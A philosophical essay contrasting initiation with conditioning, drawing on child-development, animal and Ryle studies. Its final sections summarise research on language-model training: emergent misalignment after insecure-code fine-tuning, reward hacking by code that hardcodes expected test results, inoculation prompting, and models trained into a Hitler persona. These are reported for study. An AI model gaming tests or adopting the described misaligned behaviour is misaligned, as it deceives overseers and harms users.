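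Conditioning could also produce everything in Vygotsky's story. The baby reaches out and gets a toy, much as a cat scratches at a door and somebody opens it. The interesting cases are those where the baby points at something she doesn't want to have.

In *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest* (2004), Liszkowski and colleagues varied how an adult reacted when babies pointed at interesting events in the distance. With some babies, the adult looked back and forth between the baby and the event and talked about it with pleasure. These babies pointed more often as the session went on. With others, the adult was just as cheerful but looked only at the baby, or looked only at the event. The others pointed less often over the session, but were more likely to point again during the same event, as if the first attempt had not worked.

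A smile alone did not satisfy the babies, which goes against the idea that they point to get one. The finding is evidence of joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does, but it isn't yet evidence of a norm. A baby who points again when her partner has missed the event treats the first point as a failure, but only a failure to get what she wanted, and wanting something is different from thinking that it is correct. Joint attention does supply the situation that teaching by pointing requires.

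Some philosophers and psychologists look for the child's contribution even earlier. Wittgenstein remarks in *On Certainty*, his last notes, that a child learns by believing the adult. Starting from this remark, Bax argues that a child who trusts other people must in some rudimentary way distinguish them from herself and also take them to be like her. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, whose work Moll and Kern discuss, thought that newborns show a sense of this likeness when they copy an adult who sticks out his tongue. The evidence for this is now much weaker. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found that they were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. In *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021), Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from many studies. On average the babies seemed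 to imitate, but the size of the effect varied between research groups. Bax's argument about trust doesn't need newborns to imitate, and the evidence that they do is too weak to support it.

Evidence from autistic children makes it doubtful that every child needs joint attention in its usual form. Autistic children often show less of it, yet many learn to talk and argue well. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that their development is "non-Vygotskian", and Bakhurst treats the suggestion as a serious test for his own view. Kissine and colleagues (2019) describe a few autistic children in Tunisia who spoke a formal kind of Arabic that nobody around them used in conversation and that they had apparently picked up from television. If that is right, a child can acquire much of a language without anyone attending to things with her in that language. It doesn't follow that she could do so without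 any dealings with other people, since these children's families talked to them every day in another form of Arabic.

### Children who correct a puppet

Evidence about norms proper comes from older children. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. After a child had played for a while, a puppet operated by a second experimenter asked to join in and then made a mistaken move. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it was not a mistake.

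Children of both ages objected, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when the movement was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The movement was the same in both conditions, so the children weren't simply reacting to an odd or unpleasant action. They treated it as wrong in one setting and acceptable in the other. They also responded to the puppet's mistake even though it didn't affect them, whereas the pigeon in the box doesn't correct other pigeons that fail to peck at green.

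But a child of two has already heard "no" thousands of times, and adults may well have praised her for saying it to a younger brother. So the experiment can't show that she brought this attitude to her training. She might have acquired it through training, as Moyal-Sharrock's child acquires the right attitude to a wrong sum.

In later experiments, children had less opportunity to learn the particular rule from teaching. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed three-year-olds new actions without saying what anyone should do. The children still objected when a puppet acted differently, provided the adult had performed the action as though it were familiar rather than improvised. It made no difference whether the adult had behaved like a teacher. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds would enforce a "rule"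 after seeing somebody do something once, even though nothing in that person's words or behaviour suggested that it was a rule.

These children took what a person did as what people ought to do, which is close to what Ginsborg describes. They did not learn this from reward, because nobody rewarded or required the action. They were also wrong, since there was no norm for the puppet to break. A readiness to see norms everywhere may get a child started, but she needs other people, or at least more experience, to find out which norms exist.

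In *Theory of puppets?* (2022), Packer and Moreno-Dulcey argue that psychologists too easily assume young children respond to a puppet as they would to a person. A child who scolds a puppet might be joining in a pretence the adults have set up. Pretend scolding still requires some grasp of what scolding is for, but the objection makes it harder to tell how seriously the child means it.

Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, avoided the problem by using real children. They tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, some of them small-scale. Each child learned the rules of a new sorting game and then watched another child play. The children generally intervened more often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rules than when the other child followed them. Societies differed in how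 often children intervened and in whether they protested with words or with gestures and actions. The result makes it unlikely that correcting others is peculiar to Western nurseries, though children in any society have had years of upbringing by the age of five.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes interprets such findings differently. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that humans inherit general learning processes, which many species share, but no mechanism specifically for norms. Children develop the explicit part of norm psychology, thinking and talking about what is permitted or required, through dealings with other people, who developed it in the same way. The puppet experiments do not rule this out, because all the children in them could already talk. If Heyes is right, Ginsborg's sense of appropriateness may be an early result of initiation rather than something the child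 brings to it.

Moll and Kern report an experiment with the same limitation. Four-year-olds had to get an object out of a narrow tube. Most failed, even after an adult told them about someone who had used water to solve a similar problem. When the adult instead told them that water can be used as a tool, most thought of pouring water into the tube to float the object up. It is remarkable that they evidently got more from a general statement than from an example, but they had been hearing general statements for years.

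### Apes as bystanders

In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees the chance to punish one that had stolen food. Dominant animals retaliated when the food was their own, but not when it was another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a relative. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from rewards, so reacting to others' mistakes may not be just a by-product of those two things.

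This fits the view that chimpanzees care about what happens to them and not about whether anyone has broken a rule. But the test differed from the puppet experiment, because the children were correcting a move in a game, mostly by talking, while the chimpanzees would have had to punish a theft. A person who sees a stranger's bag being snatched may do nothing and still think it wrong. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (2015), Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues found that chimpanzees looked much longer at film of other chimpanzees killing an infant than at various other scenes. Looking times don't show whether they were shocked that such a thing should happen or only found it unusual.

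*Naïve normativity*, a post on a philosophy blog, extends Ginsborg's idea to social creatures in general and proposes that they may have a sense of how others should act without needing language to express it. The proposal shows how hard it is to restrict primitive normativity to human beings. Ginsborg denied it to the parrot because the parrot only responds. But she described the child's sense of appropriateness so modestly that she could not use the child's ability to give reasons as evidence for it. The remaining evidence is the child's surprise and insistence, and an animal can show something like both.

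The evidence about doing things together has also shifted. In an experiment by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), an adult who was playing or solving a problem with a partner suddenly stopped taking part. All the children, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to get him to start again, but none of the three young chimpanzees did. *Bonobos engage in joint commitment* (Heesen et al., 2020), however, reports that bonobos reliably went back to grooming each other after researchers interrupted them, and were more likely to resume grooming a partner than to resume a solitary activity. How much they signalled to each other depended on their relationship and on which of them had been doing the grooming. An ape that returns to a partner may feel that it owes the partner something, or it may simply want more grooming. We can ask a four-year-old why she went back, and she may say that it wasn't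 fair to stop.

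## Tests for telling initiation from conditioning

A four-year-old who says it wasn't fair to stop has given a reason. A two-year-old can't do that, yet few people would conclude that her parents have only been conditioning her. The accounts so far suggest five signs that training is initiation:

1. The learner goes on correctly in new cases.
2. The learner treats some performances as mistakes, and not merely as unrewarded.
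3. The learner gives reasons and asks for them.
4. The learner can question the rule or help to change it.
5. The trainers address the learner as someone who will come to judge for himself or herself.

One of these signs is not sufficient for initiation if a merely conditioned animal can show it, and not necessary if someone can be initiated without it. The trial cases are four learners: a dog that has learned to fetch, a parrot that says "That's red" when it sees red things, a recruit whom a sergeant drills on a parade ground, and a girl who is learning to count.

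### New cases

The dog fetches sticks it has never seen before, and the parrot says "That's red" of a new bus. Both go on correctly in new cases, as the pigeon did with new shades of red. The recruit has little chance to do this, because his sergeant wants the same motions every time and would punish him for shouldering his rifle differently.

A stricter test would use new cases that are like the old ones only in the way that matters to the rule. If a girl who learned to count with bricks goes on to count knocks at the door and days until her birthday, she can hardly be going by resemblance. But a learner might fail even this test and still have been initiated. Wittgenstein's pupil goes wrong at 1000 when continuing a number series, but his teacher can still argue with him, as a trainer can't with a conditioned pigeon.

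One correct answer also shows very little. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a drunkard who makes the one chess move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would not applaud the same move by someone else, and if he can't say what was threatening his king. Ryle also considers how observers would find out whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by skill. They would watch his next shots as the wind strengthened and listen to his advice to his neighbour.

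### Drill and training

Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, held that a skilled person applies standards that a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal only meets. Applying them makes the person ready to notice a lapse and correct it.

Ryle thought that people acquire habits through drill and skills through training: "Drill dispenses with intelligence, training develops it." Drill, which he also calls conditioning, imposes repetition. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he could do it in his sleep, and children learn the alphabet in the same way. Training includes plenty of drill, but the trainer also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment. A soldier trained to read maps isn't expected to be able to do it in his sleep.

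Ryle uses "drill" more narrowly than Wittgenstein uses *Abrichtung*, and would have called most of the lesson in section 208 of the *Investigations* "training".

Ryle adds that in mere habit each performance is a replica of the one before, while in skill each performance is modified by earlier ones. His example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tries out each step and learns as he goes. But conditioning modifies performances too, as when the pigeon gradually pecks less at green. The mountaineer differs from the pigeon because he changes his step when he sees that the last one was a mistake.

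### Mistakes

A learner can recognize a mistake without being able to state any rule. A girl counts seven spoons and gets six, then says "I missed that one" and starts again. Ryle imagines a boy who has picked up chess by watching other people play. He cannot say how a knight moves, but he protests when his opponent moves one wrongly.

Cases where the wrong answer is rewarded help answer the sceptic who calls self-correction just another rewarded response. Suppose an uncle who isn't paying attention gives the girl a sweet for saying "six". If she has only learned to say what brings sweets, nothing has gone wrong. If she has learned to count, she may notice the seventh spoon while eating the sweet and realise that she was mistaken. By contrast, if the dog's owner starts to reward it for bringing back the wrong stick, the dog will learn to bring that one, and nothing in its behaviour will suggest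 that it still thinks of the stick as wrong.

*Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) quotes a remark of Ryle's that fits the contrast between initiation and conditioning. Ryle said that human beings can fail at things at which other animals cannot succeed and *cannot even fail*. A dog, for example, cannot miscount spoons.

Treating something as a mistake even when it was rewarded is the best single sign of the five. A learner who never did this could be pushed towards a standard but could not hold herself to it. The sign is necessary for an initiation that has succeeded, but it may be missing when initiation has only begun. A two-year-old who happily recites "one, two, five" shows little of this behaviour, though adults may already be initiating her.

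### The parrot and its reasons

Brandom often asks what separates a human observer from a parrot that says "Raawk, that's red" in the same circumstances. Wanderer's *Parrots* starts from this question. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom begins with what the two share, a "reliable differential responsive disposition", which means that each reliably responds to red things in one way and to other things in another. Thermostats and land mines have such dispositions too. So does a piece of iron, because it rusts in damp places but not in dry ones.

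An observer needs a disposition of this kind but must also understand the response. Brandom follows Sellars in taking this understanding to be a practical mastery of inferences, such as the one from "red" to "coloured". Brandom (2018) says that a claim is something that can both serve as a reason and need one, and that this role in reasoning separates sapience from the sentience we share with many animals.

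The number of correct inferences a learner makes matters less than whether it can use them where nobody has taught it to. Ryle does not call a parrot logical for squawking "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states the premises. Suppose an owner teaches a parrot to say "It's coloured" after "That's red", and then adds a hundred more such phrases. The parrot has learned more responses of the same kind. It would start to look like a reasoner if it used what it had learned about tomatoes to take back a remark about a bus.

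The same problem arises with a child who has learned reasons by heart. Queloz (2016), in *Wittgenstein on the Chain of Reasons*, draws on Wittgenstein's remarks to define a consideration X as a reason for a person S to do Y if the norms that apply to S in that context allow a step of reasoning from X to Y. The definition doesn't cover what went through the person's mind. Wittgenstein thought that people often justify an action afterwards by describing a route they could have taken to it. So a pupil who recites a good reason without understanding it has still produced a good reason. Her teacher has to find out what else she can do with it, for instance whether she notices that it also supports something she denies.

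Giving reasons is not always necessary either. Ryle points out that we can ask for someone's grounds for accepting a proposition, but not for her grounds for being skilled at cards. Wittgenstein held that chains of reasons come to an end, because reasons that depend on a practice cannot justify that practice. If asked why eight comes after seven, the girl may say that it just does, and most adults would not give a much better answer.

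### Questioning the rule

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, made the best-known use of the idea of initiation in an inaugural lecture in London in December 1963, published as *Education as initiation* (1964). He wanted to avoid choosing between teachers who passed on a tradition and teachers who encouraged children to think freely. The University of Warwick lecture notes quote his adaptation of a line of Kant's, "Content without criticism is blind, but criticism without content is empty". On this view, the pupil joins others in looking after a culture, which includes examining it.

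Indoctrination shows what happens when the examining is missing. Suppose a boy at a sect's school is taught that the founder's prophecy came true. He knows nine arguments for this, notices when a classmate garbles one, and can answer new objections. When he asks whether somebody could have written the prophecy after the events it describes, his teacher says that only a corrupt person would ask that, and he doesn't ask again.

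Unlike the parrot, the boy goes on to new cases, recognises mistakes and gives reasons. The sect has initiated him into its way of arguing, though Peters would not have called the result education. The ability to question a rule is therefore a better test for telling education from indoctrination than for telling initiation from conditioning.

In the 1960s and early 1970s, philosophers of education disagreed about whether indoctrination was a matter of the teacher's method, the content of the lesson or the teacher's intention. *Another Look At Indoctrination* argues that all sides neglected the learner's experience. This correction is useful because a teacher who means well can still leave a pupil feeling that doubt is disloyal. But an indoctrinated pupil may sincerely feel that he has thought everything through, so how he responds to a good objection is better evidence than how free he feels.

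Someone who can question a rule by giving reasons against it is not just conditioned. Refusing to obey shows much less, since a dog may lie down instead of fetching. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that children are free because they may react differently to the same lesson on different days. Giesinger, in *Free Will and Education*, replies that a person whose actions were wholly unpredictable would experience them as arbitrary. He argues that freedom is the ability to act on reasons one accepts.

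Not every initiate has to be able to change the rules, either. The girl needs to be able to ask whether a particular count was right, though she will probably never change the way people count.

### How the trainers address the learner

Suppose a pupil lies to his teacher, and the teacher resents it. Giesinger takes this as a sign that the teacher holds the pupil responsible, if less so than an adult. People don't blame a dog in this way for biting, though they may try to change its behaviour. The teacher also wants the pupil to accept that lying is wrong, which is different from wanting his behaviour to change. The pupil may accept this only because the teacher has authority, but he can also refuse. Giesinger calls education a communication of reasons in this sense, even when the teacher offers no argument.

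Being addressed like this is not sufficient, because people scold their dogs and chat to their parrots. It isn't strictly necessary for learning a particular practice either. Ryle's chess player learned by watching, which he could have done without anyone having his future in mind.

Peters described new pupils as "barbarians outside the gates", whom the teacher has to bring into the citadel of civilisation. This image makes it hard to see how anyone could address them. Biesta (1996), in *Education, not initiation*, rejects its assumption that children must first come to share something with others before they can take part in "real" social interaction. He seems right, since a father and his daughter are already interacting when she calls a piece of fur "kitty". But initiation need not start with a child who shares nothing with others. In *On Education and Initiation* (2009), Luntley points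 out that an initiate joins in and does more than passively receive beliefs and values. He thinks it is still a serious challenge to explain how she goes from joining in to being a full member.

### The four learners compared

The girl appears twice in the comparison, because she changes so much between three and six.

| | Dog | Parrot | Recruit | Girl at three | Girl at six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
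| **New cases** | Yes, with similar objects | Yes, with similar colours | Little opportunity | No; she recites numbers but can't say how many spoons there are | Yes, even with days and knocks |
| **Mistakes** | No | No | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| **Reasons** | No | No | Yes, if anyone asks | No | Some: "I counted them twice" |
| **Questioning** | No | No | Yes, but not on parade | No | A little: "What's the last number?" |
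| **Address** | Only in play | Only if its owner likes to | No | Yes | Yes |

The recruit is being conditioned if we judge by how the sergeant treats him, but his abilities make him a full participant in giving and asking for reasons. He acquired those abilities long before he joined the army, and the sergeant relies on them whenever he gives an order. Bäckström and Gustafsson discuss Ryle's comparison between a soldier obediently fixing his bayonet and a bird migrating. Both descriptions explain what is happening by citing a disposition, but only the description of the soldier implies that he has learned some lessons and not forgotten them.

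At three, the girl handles new cases worse than the parrot does. Her only advantage is how people address her, and they could address the parrot the same way. The difference is that her parents are right to expect her to learn to judge for herself. Nobody could see that by watching a single lesson. If she fell ill and never learned to count, her parents would still have been initiating her.

### Method, learner, practice or result

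Ryle's distinction between drill and training places the difference between initiation and conditioning in the method. Rödl places it in the learner, Williams and Medina place it largely in the practice, and Stickney's remarks on mastery suggest looking at the result. Each of these can make the difference when the others stay the same. The sergeant's method produces an obedient soldier or a well-behaved dog, depending on the learner. A child may learn "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" by the same drill as "one, two, three, four", but only the numbers are a step towards counting, because the people around her use them to count. Two children may learn the numbers together, and one may go on to count spoons while the other only recites them.

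A teacher can use conditioning for part of an initiation, so there is no single point at which the two differ. The test is whether the learner is only conditioned. Peters evidently agreed that conditioning can play a part. According to The Spectator (1967), which reviewed a later collection he edited, his list of the aspects of becoming educated began with training in skills and in habits such as honesty, and only later came to critical thinking.

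### A difference of degree or of kind

The philosopher Jason Stanley reads Ryle as a behaviourist, for whom a skill is just a long and complicated list of dispositions to move in certain ways. On that view, the girl would differ from the parrot only in having more responses. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle meant a difference in kind, which shows in the questions it makes sense to ask. We can ask a skilled clown who taught him to fall like that and whether it was hard to learn, but someone who asks such questions about a blink has misunderstood what a blink is.

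This is the better reading of Ryle, who says repeatedly that skills are a distinct sort of disposition. It doesn't settle whether he was right, because people could find a question natural and still be wrong about what lies behind the behaviour. But the rewarded mistake supports him, because learning a hundred more phrases does not bring the parrot any closer to thinking that it was wrong when it got the nut. A difference in kind can still come about gradually, as it does when a pupil learns to read.

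### Whether origins matter

Ryle wrote that what distinguishes sensible operations from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure". He was arguing against the idea that an action is intelligent only if planning came before it, and did not have conditioning in mind. But his remark also applies to the woman who learned her multiplication tables for sweets and no longer multiplies to get them.

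Elsewhere Ryle says that skills are learned, which seems to make their origins essential. Bäckström and Gustafsson consider a clown so gifted that he fell beautifully the first time he tried. His skill is real, and if asked who taught him, he can say that nobody had to. They conclude that Ryle was describing what sort of thing a skill is, not requiring every skilled person to have had lessons. If so, a skill doesn't require a good history, which makes it less likely that a bad history rules one out.

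The best argument that origins matter comes from the debate about free will. Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, hold that a person acts freely if she identifies with her reasons, however she came to have them. Giesinger objects that brainwashing could produce this identification. The victim would feel that she was doing what she wanted, and Giesinger thinks this makes her loss of freedom worse. In his view, manipulation is wrong because it bypasses the learner's ability to accept or reject what others demand of her.

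That objection is strong against the sect's school but weak against drilling a one-year-old, because she doesn't yet have the ability that drilling would bypass. Giesinger says that children have a basic ability to act on reasons from the age of two or three, and that the conflict between freedom and education does not arise before then. He also thinks that reasons a child first accepts on authority can gradually become her own.

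A learner's origins also matter as evidence. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping its hoof, including sums it had never been set before. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner, or when the questioner did not know the answer. It had learned to stop tapping when people unknowingly made a slight movement of the head. Its owner had rewarded right answers for years, and the horse could earn those rewards either by doing arithmetic or by watching people. An examiner who knows what a learner was rewarded for therefore knows which other explanations to rule out. Once she has ruled them out, she has no reason to count the rewards against the learner.

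## How language models are trained and what the training instils

Pfungst had to find out by experiment what the horse Clever Hans had learned from his rewards. A language model's developers have an advantage over Pfungst because they can write formulas for what its training rewards. These formulas help to show which explanations of the model's behaviour are worth testing, but they don't settle what it has learned.

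A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the sequence produces a reply. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that are adjusted during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual stages of training.

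### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first stage, developers often train a model on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text from the web, books and computer code. At each place in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss, which measures the error, is −ln *p*. If a text reads "a lemon is yellow" and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.20 after "a lemon is", the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the probability of "yellow" rises to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39.

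The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If the text had said that a lemon is blue, the algorithm would have made "blue" more likely. But people mostly write that lemons are yellow, and they often give reasons for their beliefs, so a model that predicts their writing well must also predict those reasons. After "the street lamp made the car look yellow, but in daylight it was", a good model gives "white" a higher probability than "yellow".

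A model that has only been pretrained continues a text instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, such a model completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida.

### Learning to answer

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to answer requests. Developers collect examples of requests with good answers and train the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining, summed over the tokens of each answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, for a total of 3.91. If training raises the last probability to 0.4, the total falls to 2.53. The model still learns by imitation, but it now imitates an assistant.

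Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. In preference training, a person, or today often another model, compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Suppose the request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer says that "the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing", and the other says that people built a special rocket. The judge picks the second and doesn't have to give a reason.

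Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model's probability that a judge would prefer it is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). This is 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 73 per cent for a gap of 1, and 88 per cent for a gap of 2. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. Suppose two answers were equally likely at first, and one scores 1 point more. At the best balance between score and penalty, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if the penalty's strength is 1, and 7.4 times as likely if it is 0.5.

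A program can check some answers without a judge. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method makes the two right attempts more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above the average, and the six wrong ones less likely, because theirs is 0.25 below it. An attempt that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Code that passes the tests by containing the expected results, without solving the problem, also gets that reward, which is an example of reward hacking.

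A further kind of training uses written principles together with the reasons for them. Anthropic published a constitution in 2026 that describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company trains on it. Claude writes many documents about the constitution, and stories about AI systems that behave well, and a model learns to predict these texts like any others. Suppose one of them says "Claude refused to threaten the engineer because", and then gives the reason. If the model's probability for that reason rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the loss falls from 3.91 to 1.61. The model thus learns to produce the reasons themselves. Other training examples show Claude giving and explaining advice that follows the constitution.

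### The likeness to operant conditioning

Reinforcement learning is the stage most like the pigeon's training. The model's behaviour is scored, and similar behaviour then becomes more or less frequent, whether or not the model in any sense understands why. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for twenty years, lists several parallels with animal training. An animal rewarded at the end of a long sequence may not be able to tell which of its actions earned the reward, so dog trainers sound a clicker at the exact moment the dog does the right thing. The essay suggests that people who rate a model's answers could similarly mark the step where its reasoning first went wrong.

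Kutasov and colleagues report that the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, and that the models then sometimes behaved badly in tests where they acted on their own through tools such as email. Similarly, a dog that learned to sit at a class in the park may not sit at home, because the park was part of the cue, and practising in several places helps. The researchers reduced the models' bad behaviour by adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations and making the background instructions more varied. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use in answering them.

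In pretraining and instruction tuning, nobody rewards anything the model does. A pigeon's trainer has to wait for a peck, or something like one, before she can reward it. A model's developers can raise the probability of a sentence it has never produced, because somebody else has already written it. Reinforcement learning does use rewards, but they play a different role than they do for the pigeon. Grain works because the pigeon is hungry, whereas the model's score is a number used to calculate changes to its weights, and this calculation does not require the model to want a high score.

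A model's trained behaviour also does not normally undergo extinction, the fading of a conditioned response when rewards stop, because developers usually leave the model's weights fixed after release. Further training can still override the behaviour.

For the puzzle about initiation, the most important difference between language models and trained animals is that the models learn from language. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red could be said to show pattern-governed behaviour in Sellars's sense, but its training produces pecks, while a model's training can produce sentences that give reasons for other things the model does. Developers can also include an explanation of the training's purpose in the training itself, whereas an experimenter can't explain to a pigeon why it is being given grain.

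Several experiments test how such explanations affect what a model learns. A model trained with an explanation may behave differently from one trained without it because it is sensitive to reasons, in which case what it learns depends on what the explanation supports. Or it may have learned to associate certain words with certain behaviour. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by rewording the explanation without changing the reason it gives, or by removing the reason while keeping the words.

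### Insecure code, with and without an excuse

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

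Betley's team also trained models on a second set of examples, in which users requested the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers in the two sets were identical, the training evidently instilled something besides the answers. The researchers suggested that a malicious assistant is the natural explanation for flaws nobody requested, but not for flaws a teacher requested. If so, the models were sensitive to the purpose of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

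Dubiński and colleagues then tested the excuse more closely. They asked seven versions of GPT-4.1, all trained on the teaching examples, eight general questions, such as what the model really thought about women and men. The models gave almost no misaligned answers when asked plainly. When the researchers put the same questions inside a request from someone preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. One of them said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way.

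Students may need examples of bad code, but that is no reason to say that women belong in the kitchen. The words about teaching had become a cue for bad behaviour, even where teaching did not excuse it. This favours association, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. A fuller test would also express the teaching purpose in words unlike any in the training examples. If only the familiar wording brought out bad answers, the case for association would be stronger.

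The same researchers showed how narrow such a cue can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison, and all of those were for fish. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Misalignment can also spread through training data that contains no reasons. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned too. Sensitivity to reasons can't explain this result, because a list of numbers doesn't justify anything.

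### Instructions that change what a model learns

Two studies from late 2025 used explanations deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without further instruction, the model picked up both habits. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. When they later left the instruction out, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. The instruction had apparently prevented the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default.

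The method also worked on insecure code. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it for the tests. The models still wrote insecure code, but the broader misbehaviour almost disappeared. A harmless instruction worded almost the same as an effective one, but with no mention of errors in the code, did not have this effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in four settings in a study also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated by passing the test shown in the request while failing others. When the training requests asked for code that cheated this way, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than when the requests didn't ask for it. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using a particular programming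 language, worked much worse.

These results suggest an inference that people often make. A pupil whose teacher tells her to speak Spanish during a lesson does not conclude that she should speak it at home, because she knows that she spoke it to follow an instruction that applied only to the lesson.

A more modest explanation depends only on the loss. Suppose a model would give a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, but the instruction raises this to 0.90. The loss on that answer falls from 4.61 to 0.11 before the model has learned anything, so training has little left to change. Tan and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, which requires only that the instruction make the answer more probable, whether or not it also justifies the answer.

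They supported it with an experiment in which they first taught a model to speak Spanish whenever the instructions said "You are Bob." After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against learning Spanish. The name itself gives little reason to speak Spanish, but the model had learned to expect the two together. A similar link between the name Alice and capital letters gave a weaker result.

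Other findings suggest that exact wording matters more than it should if the model were responding to reasons. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct helped, but it became much less effective when they changed "behave" to "respond". Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included ninety answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when they received this instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Some also gave that name when the instruction was *never* to adopt an unexpected character, which is hard to explain if the models were acting on what the instruction permitted.

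Yet models do not always confuse an instruction with its opposite. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using answers the model had produced under a similar instruction. After this training, the opposite instruction no longer brought out any misaligned answers, while the original wording still did in 11.6 per cent of cases.

A better test would compare two instructions that make the same behaviour equally probable, only one of which justifies it. For insecure code, one might describe the assistant as malicious and the other might say that students need examples of mistakes. If they prevented misalignment equally well, probability would be enough to explain the effect. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations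 between 0.57 and 0.90. These correlations are imperfect, so justification could matter as well.

### A belief that did not protect the model

An instruction affects only the examples it accompanies. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to give a model the same excuse in advance, as a belief. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates, and even approved of the particular hacks it would later learn.

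Jose and Stastny then gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing them. It learned to hack and became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. When the researchers put the excuse in the training instructions instead, models learned to hack but were hardly more misaligned than models that never hacked.

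If the model had taken the documents as a reason to think hacking was innocent, they should have had some of the instruction's effect. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misconduct. In a further experiment, documents that linked hacking with certain ethical views produced models that hacked and held those views, so the method could create new associations even though it could not reliably undo this one.

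The failure might also have occurred because the model was sensitive to reasons and found the excuse a bad one. Someone who reads thousands of articles explaining that cheating is a public service may likewise begin to distrust the authors. It would be worth testing this by training one model on documents with a good argument for allowing hacks and another on documents with a feeble argument in the same vocabulary. The two models should behave differently only if they respond to the arguments.

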